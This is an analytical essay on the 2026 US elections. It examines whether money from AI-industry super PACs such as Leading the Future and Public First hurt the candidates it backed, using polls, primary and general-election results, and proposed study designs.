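The progressive think tank Data for Progress concluded that Democrats who accept corporate PAC money "perform significantly worse" against a Republican. González and Goba, who report this finding, do not say how much worse the Democrats did, or whether the think tank studied real elections or asked voters about invented candidates.

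Data for Progress seems more likely to have used invented candidates than real election results. Because corporate PACs favor incumbents, who usually win, a simple comparison of real results would probably make Democrats who take the money look stronger. An analyst could correct for incumbency and for how Democratic each district is, but that would be a much more ambitious study than the quoted phrase suggests. If Data for Progress used invented candidates, it measured how people react when a pollster tells them about the money, which is not how most voters find out.

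End Citizens United, which runs the pledge against corporate PAC money, claims in *ECU Unrig Washington Hits 200+ Candidates* (2026) that its new data "proves that these candidates are making the right call electorally". The data come from a poll of battleground voters that it commissioned in April. Corruption in Washington was a top concern for 42% of respondents, about level with threats to democracy (43%) and the cost of groceries and gas (40%). Some 74% said corruption affects what they pay for health care and prescription drugs, and 65% said the same of groceries and everyday goods.

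These numbers suggest that voters would listen to a candidate who talked about corruption. They don't show that refusing corporate money wins votes, because the memo doesn't compare candidates, real or hypothetical, who refuse it with those who don't. A voter who worries about corruption may be thinking of something else, such as President Trump's business dealings or members of Congress who trade stocks.

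The memo also cites 2018, when three-quarters of the leading Democratic challengers took the pledge and Democrats won the House. An unpopular president helped Democratic challengers that year, whether or not they had signed. Isolating the pledge's effect would require comparing signers and non-signers in similar districts.

### Why an effect in a poll can shrink in a campaign

In all these polls, the pollster tells every respondent about the money, which doesn't happen in real campaigns. In April, the Politico pollsters also asked which political groups people had heard of.

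| Group | Americans who had heard of it |
|---|---|
| National Rifle Association | 48% |
| Planned Parenthood Action Fund | 36% |
| Leading the Future | 9% |
| Fairshake | 3% |

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network, evidently remained almost unknown even after spending about $130 million on the 2024 elections. When the pollsters asked who was spending the most on the midterms, 29% of respondents wrongly named oil and gas groups, the most common answer.

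Voters who have heard of Leading the Future also have to know which candidate it supports. Its advertisements carry its affiliates' names and seldom mention AI, so someone who knows the group from the news could see a Think Big ad praising a Democrat for standing up to drug companies and not connect the ad to Leading the Future.

Even voters with a particular interest in a group often miss its role in elections. The Jerusalem Post describes a Mellman Group survey of 800 registered Jewish voters, conducted for the Jewish Electorate Institute from 13 to 23 March. Only 11% had heard a "great deal" about what pro-Israel groups were doing in the early 2026 primaries, though those groups had been in the news for years.

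To illustrate roughly how much this matters, suppose a Democrat would get 50% of the vote in a two-way race if nobody knew about her AI backing, and that a fifth of her supporters who learn about it vote for her opponent instead. Both numbers are made up, and a fifth is probably too high for a general election.

| Share of her supporters who learn of the money | Vote share she loses | Change in the gap between the candidates |
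|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 100% | 10 points | 20 points |

The bottom row represents the situation in a poll. The top row is closer to an ordinary campaign, since only 9% had heard of Leading the Future. The advertisements also win some votes, or nobody would buy them. If they added three points to her share, she would come out ahead as long as fewer than about 30% of her supporters found out who had paid. AI money could therefore repel voters who know about it and still help the candidate it supports.

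The share who switch would also vary from race to race. In a general election, a Democratic voter who wants to punish a Democrat over the candidate's donors has to stay home or help a Republican, which could hurt the party's chances of controlling Congress. In a primary, she can choose another Democrat. Primary voters also tend to follow politics more closely, so more of them will know about the money. Ocasio-Cortez's warning to Democrats should therefore be most accurate in primaries, where the AI networks spent most of their money.

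In a campaign, unlike in a poll, a candidate can also respond to criticism that AI money backs her. She can say that she never asked for the advertisements, that she voted for strict AI rules anyway, or that her opponent also has wealthy backers. Some voters will believe her, and others may conclude that the two candidates are equally compromised.

A better test would show real advertisements to a random sample of voters. Half would see the advertisements as they aired, and half would see them with an added line naming the AI investors who paid for them. The researchers would then ask everyone which candidate they preferred, without mentioning donors. Any difference between the halves would come from the added line. This design would also show whether naming the donors only weakens the advertisements or leaves the candidate worse off than if they had never aired, and only the second result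 would fit the word "toxic".

Voters can lose trust in a politician and still vote for her. A Democrat's supporters may choose her over a Republican but doubt her when she asks them to accept a compromise on AI. Ocasio-Cortez meant something close to this when she wrote of authority. Pollsters would miss it if they asked only about voting. They would have to ask whether people trust a particular legislator to regulate AI, before and after telling them who backs her.

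### How voters find out

If voters' reactions depend largely on whether they know who funds a candidate, the candidate's opponents have a good reason to tell them. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that until people realize where money comes from, "a lot of people don't judge it". Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said, "Democrats' best approach is to make their spending an issue."

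Many Democrats tried something like this in the autumn. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, which cost an estimated $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. One of the new advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate in North Carolina, because an AI super PAC supported her. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported a further $4 million campaign against Republican incumbents in four swing districts.

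Tech Oversight, which opposes the AI networks, considers this strong evidence about voters because campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, and more than 130 reached the same conclusion. The argument is reasonable, since a campaign that misjudges its audience wastes money and may lose the election. But the most common advertisements linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living, or to a corrupt Washington in general. The campaigns' tests are therefore better evidence of resentment toward the industry than of the effect of naming a candidate's AI donors. Campaigns also copy one another, so their decisions were not all independent.

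The AI networks' own behavior may also reflect voter distrust. Observers told Sledge that the super PACs avoided contested general elections because they had realized how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Fear of a backlash is a plausible motive, but a network that wants allies in both parties would have reason to avoid the races that decide control of Congress even if AI were popular. Its money also goes further in a primary with little other advertising.

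Trackers make the opponents' work easier. Common Dreams quotes a promise that Demand Progress's AI Money Watch will let Americans see "which candidates the biggest AI Super PAC is buying". Few undecided voters are likely to look up their representative on such a site, but reporters and rival campaigns probably will, and they can turn an entry into a headline, a debate question or an advertisement within a day. Without a tracker, they would first have to work out that Think Big belongs to Leading the Future.

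This effort was aimed mostly at Republicans, however. Rouhandeh calculated in late October that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million against them and less than $1 million against Democrats. Guardrails Alliance attacked candidates of both parties, but a Democrat with AI backing usually had to worry about exposure only when running against another Democrat. After the primary, her Republican opponent could raise the subject only if he had no AI backing himself and was willing to remind voters of an industry that President Trump supports.

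## How candidates backed by AI money fared in 2026

Almost every candidate backed by AI money won in the primaries. By early July, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates, according to CNBC. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Alex Bores had lost.

These numbers are weaker evidence against Ocasio-Cortez's warning than they appear, because of which candidates the networks chose. They appear strong because her warning should have been most accurate in primaries.

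### How a network gets a high win rate

A group can win nearly all its races by supporting people who would have won anyway. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who rarely lose.

The cryptocurrency network Fairshake is the clearest example of how this inflates a win rate. After the November election, its spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. White sorted the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 in which the outcome was in doubt. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and thinks it is meant to reward politicians loyal to the industry and to improve the group's statistics.

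Leading the Future followed Fairshake's model and seems to have made some similar choices. In April it promised $1.5 million for three Republicans: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Fox News described their districts as reliably Republican. All three had primary challengers, so outside money could have mattered, but President Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan. The money is more likely to have mattered for Chris Gober in Texas, because American Mission paid for much of the advertising supporting him.

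The win rate therefore can't show whether AI money helped candidates, but it does put a rough limit on how much the money could have hurt them. If AI backing had regularly lowered candidates' primary results by ten points, some of the weaker favorites would probably have lost.

### Jackson's loss and Bean's win in Illinois

Illinois voted on 17 March, nine days before Ocasio-Cortez's post. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, supported two former House members who were trying to return. Jackson lost in the 2nd district despite the $1.4 million the network spent on him, and Melissa Bean won in the 8th.

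Fortune (2026) reported that week that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois. This was mainly true of cryptocurrency. According to White, cryptocurrency groups spent $10.3 million in a failed attempt to defeat Juliana Stratton, a Democrat running for the Senate, and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won the Democratic primary in the 7th district. Three weeks later, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported that the AI groups had won nearly all the races they had entered. An early version of Transformer's tracker listed eight top races for AI spending. The backed candidates had won five, Jackson had lost his, and two were undecided.

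Jackson's defeat is weak evidence that AI money repelled voters. He pleaded guilty in 2013 to spending campaign funds on himself and went to prison, which gave voters a reason to hesitate regardless of who paid for his advertisements. Bean, who won, had represented her district from 2005 to 2011 and had no such history. Both had the same backer and ran in the same state on the same day, so their records explain the different results better than the money does.

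### How much the networks spent on Bores

Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came a close second and Jack Schlossberg a distant third. The race attracted more outside money than any other House primary in 2026, though published totals range from $21 million to more than $40 million.

Spending figures for Bores's race differ mostly because sources count different groups. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First's network spent about $15 million for him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts spending for him at nearly $19 million because it counts three AI-focused PACs. The other two are probably Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, and the smaller Dream NYC, funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. WYSU (2026) also counts other technology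 groups. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) gives the total for all outside groups.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | The two main AI networks | Sledge |
| More than $23 million | The two main AI networks | WYSU |
| $27 million | All AI-focused super PACs | Rogelberg |
| More than $29 million | AI and other technology groups | WYSU |
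| More than $40 million | All outside groups | Sataua |

The last two rows differ because Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to help Lasher, a sum that could legally go only to an outside group. It isn't clear why the first two rows differ, but Sledge may have left out money that Public First's network passed on to other groups.

Bores had $19 million in AI money on his side, more than twice the $8 million against him. These are the most useful figures for judging Ocasio-Cortez's prediction.

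### Three explanations for his defeat

Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, and he lost. But the network did not get a friendlier member of Congress, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too and supports a moratorium on data centers. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Kovacevich thinks such campaigns are partly meant to warn other politicians, but this one was an ambiguous warning because it also showed legislators that writing an AI law can attract $19 million in support.

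AI safety advocates say the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited "the backlash from their push" with lifting Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning, and noted that the network did not celebrate the result. A day before the vote, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argued that Fairshake's methods fail on an issue that matters to voters as much as AI does. Bores encouraged this reaction, writing a week before the primary that Leading the Future's spending was "in its way, a credential" (Bores, 2026).

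There was probably some backlash, but Calvin's evidence can't show how large it was. Bores rose in the polls while his supporters were spending $19 million on him, and that much advertising could lift a little-known state legislator even if nobody minded the attacks.

The third explanation is the closest to what Ocasio-Cortez predicted. In a debate, Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies supporting him (Fortune, 2026). Voters in this race had heard far more about AI money than voters elsewhere, and they chose a candidate no AI group had spent heavily to elect. But observers had expected Lasher to win, and his $10 million from Bloomberg makes it hard to argue that Democrats were rejecting big donors in general. Bores also finished much closer than his early polls suggested. AI money may have lost him some votes, but the advertising it bought may well have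 won him more.

In Utah on the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who had criticized AI super PACs during his campaign, won his race for the state senate. But Blake Moore, a Republican congressman who did not oppose a large planned data center, beat a challenger who had made the project a central issue. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not "proving politically toxic", though that doesn't mean accepting the industry's help hurt candidates.

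### Leading the Future retreats to safe seats

Leading the Future spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, and about $10 million in all, although it still had $31 million in July, when Axios suggested that its biggest spending might be yet to come.

The Leading the Future network reported no new donations for July to September, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An aide to Ron Conway, one of the network's founding donors, said Conway regretted giving it money. Stan reports that in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

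The network also became less strict about whom it helped. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a House member who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Most of the $4.65 million it disclosed in the month to mid-October went to uncompetitive races, so it was unlikely to change who sat in Congress, though it may have earned some goodwill from members who were going to win anyway.

Groups that want stricter rules were expanding at the same time. Tomorrow Together, a new super PAC that Rob Flaherty helps lead, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

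This retreat makes Ocasio-Cortez's prediction harder to test. Leading the Future spent most of its autumn money in safe districts, where a candidate who wins by thirty points could lose three to a backlash without anyone noticing.

### The general election

Democrats won by a wide margin on 3 November. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. By some measures it was their best result since Watergate.

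Molly White, who tracks AI and cryptocurrency money together, wrote the most widely cited analysis of the industry's losses, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Most of the races the two industries entered were safe, and their candidates won those. But White found that the side they supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning of 4 November. She counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which rates elections, listed it as a toss-up or as leaning to one party. Across those twelve races, the industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

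Cryptocurrency groups supplied roughly nine-tenths of the money spent on the losing side in the twelve races White lists. They spent more than $64 million in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won and returned to the Senate. AI groups put about $7 million behind candidates who lost. They backed the loser in six races and the winner in two, and spent on both sides in one. White lists no AI money in the other three.

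The table shows the larger sums of AI money spent on competitive races, using figures from White and Sataua. Some totals include primary spending, and the margins in Montana and North Carolina come from incomplete counts. Alliance for a Better Future is a group that favors the AI industry and supports Republicans.

| Race | Candidate backed | AI group | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost by 4 points |
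| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost by 6 points |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost by 3 points |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won by 5 points |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost by 5 points |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
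| Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won by 7 points |
| Michigan, Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Lost |

Alliance for a Better Future also spent smaller sums on Republican Senate candidates in Iowa and Kansas, who both lost. That brings the count to ten AI-backed Republicans, nine of whom lost, and two AI-backed Democrats, who both won. The only Republican winner, Ricketts, ran against an independent. Democrats won every one of these races in which they were on the ballot, regardless of which AI network spent money or which side it supported. The candidates' party therefore explains these results much better than their AI backing does.

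In Florida's 25th district, each main AI-funded network supported a different candidate, so voters could not vote against AI money by choosing between Moskowitz and Singer. Singer received more than three times as much AI-funded support as Moskowitz and lost.

### Graham's defeat in South Carolina

The Senate race in South Carolina is the strongest evidence for the view that AI money had become toxic. The AI groups spent more on it than on any other competitive general election race. Their candidate, Graham, faced an opponent who made AI an issue, and she lost a seat that her party normally holds. Estimates of the groups' spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. The highest estimate combines spending by American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC in the same network that promotes data centers.

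Annie Andrews's "Data Center Darline" ads portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting his data center than about the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Observers still widely considered the seat reliably Republican in mid-September, although some recent polls had encouraged Democrats, according to Wu's *Democratic group launches campaign to boost Graham challenger* (2026).

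Andrews might have won without the nickname. Democrats also took Republican Senate seats in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists no AI money. Graham had other prominent backers, including a Republican super PAC that put $5 million into the race, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million*. As Newsweek describes them, the advertisements were more about data centers and Trump than about who was funding Graham's campaign. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, so an attack on data centers could have worked even if voters didn't care about AI donors.

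A Republican backed by several million dollars from AI investors still lost this race to an opponent who talked about AI. Leading the Future had avoided such races, and this result will not encourage it to enter more.

### What the groups claimed afterwards

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists four winning Democrats whom Carson's network had supported: Rutinel, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Wiener. But the network's Republicans did badly apart from Ricketts, with losses for Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Singer and Marques. Public First wanted allies in both parties, which will be harder to achieve when most of the candidates it helped elect to Congress are Democrats.

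Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had the most impressive record, since every candidate they opposed in the general election lost. Gage counts this as 11 out of 11, but her total includes Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

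Leading the Future did not claim victory and said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort and 2028 will show who actually cares". All three Republicans it backed in competitive races had lost, and the only candidate it backed who won a competitive race was Moskowitz, a Democrat.

### How Democrats with AI backing did

Most Democrats backed by AI money won, and their results matter most for Ocasio-Cortez's prediction because she was mainly addressing Democrats. Ritchie Torres and Josh Gottheimer, both endorsed by Leading the Future, kept seats that Cook rated as solidly Democratic. November results in such districts are a poor test of her prediction, because a Democrat who wins the primary there is almost certain to win the general election.

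Direct donations, which candidates can refuse, are a better match for her appeal. Citation Needed's *Elections*, part of White's tracker, lists 20 candidates who received money from AI companies and executives in races where AI super PACs spent nothing. Ten were Democrats, and eight of those won in November:

| Democrat | Office | Direct AI contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff | Senate, Georgia | $112,750 |
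| Hakeem Jeffries | House, New York | $104,300 |
| Roy Cooper | Senate, North Carolina | $99,500 |
| Ro Khanna | House, California | $97,367 |
| Katherine Clark | House, Massachusetts | $96,000 |
| Sam Liccardo | House, California | $93,500 |
| Ben Ray Luján | Senate, New Mexico | $89,050 |
| John Hickenlooper | Senate, Colorado | $73,027 |

The other two, Angie Craig in Minnesota and Seth Moulton in Massachusetts, lost Senate primaries. They had received less AI money than any of the eight winners, so the money is an unlikely cause of their defeats. Ossoff and Cooper are the most informative cases, because Georgia and North Carolina were not safe states. Neither seems to have suffered noticeably for accepting about $100,000 from people in the industry, though a small loss of votes would have been hard to detect in a good year for Democrats.

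Jimmy Gomez of California is the main exception. In April, campaigners had asked him and four other House Democrats to disavow Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance then spent against him, and he lost his seat in November. His Los Angeles district is overwhelmingly Democratic, so the national swing can't explain his loss.

Gomez's defeat fits Ocasio-Cortez's warning better than any other result in 2026, but it is only one race. He was already vulnerable in 2022, three years before the AI super PAC Leading the Future existed, when he beat another Democrat by less than three points.

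### What a fair comparison would need

The win-loss record of AI-backed candidates can't show whether the money hurt them, because donors choose whom to support. If a network backs favorites, most of them will win even if its advertisements do nothing. Many endangered Republicans will lose in a good year for Democrats, even with advertisements that help them.

Donors in other industries also did badly on election night. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, reports that the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost and that two billionaires, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, lost their own races. Either voters turned against rich donors in general or those donors had mostly backed Republicans, and neither explanation is specific to AI.

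A fair test would compare candidates of the same party in similar seats. A researcher could match all Republican House candidates who had AI industry backing with Republicans who did not, based on the district's 2024 vote, incumbency, and each side's spending. If AI money hurt candidates, those with AI backing should have lost more ground since 2024 than their matches. The researcher would then repeat the comparison for Democrats, and separately for primaries.

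Such a study should also record whether an opponent told voters about the money. If AI-backed candidates did worse only when an opponent had done so, that would support the idea that voters punish AI money once they know about it. If they did equally badly either way, the cause would probably be something else about the candidates. The sample would be small, since AI super PACs spent on only 68 seats and few of those races were close.

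No study of this kind seems to have appeared in the month after the election. The closest was a Newsweek analysis that scored every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were boosters.

Newsweek does not compare the 13 out of 15 with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress already leaned toward the booster end on data centers, averaging 3.64 on a five-point scale compared with 1.97 for Democrats. If most of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too, the figure would mean very little. Newsweek also based its scores on votes and public statements, not donations, so a Republican could count as a booster without receiving any industry money.
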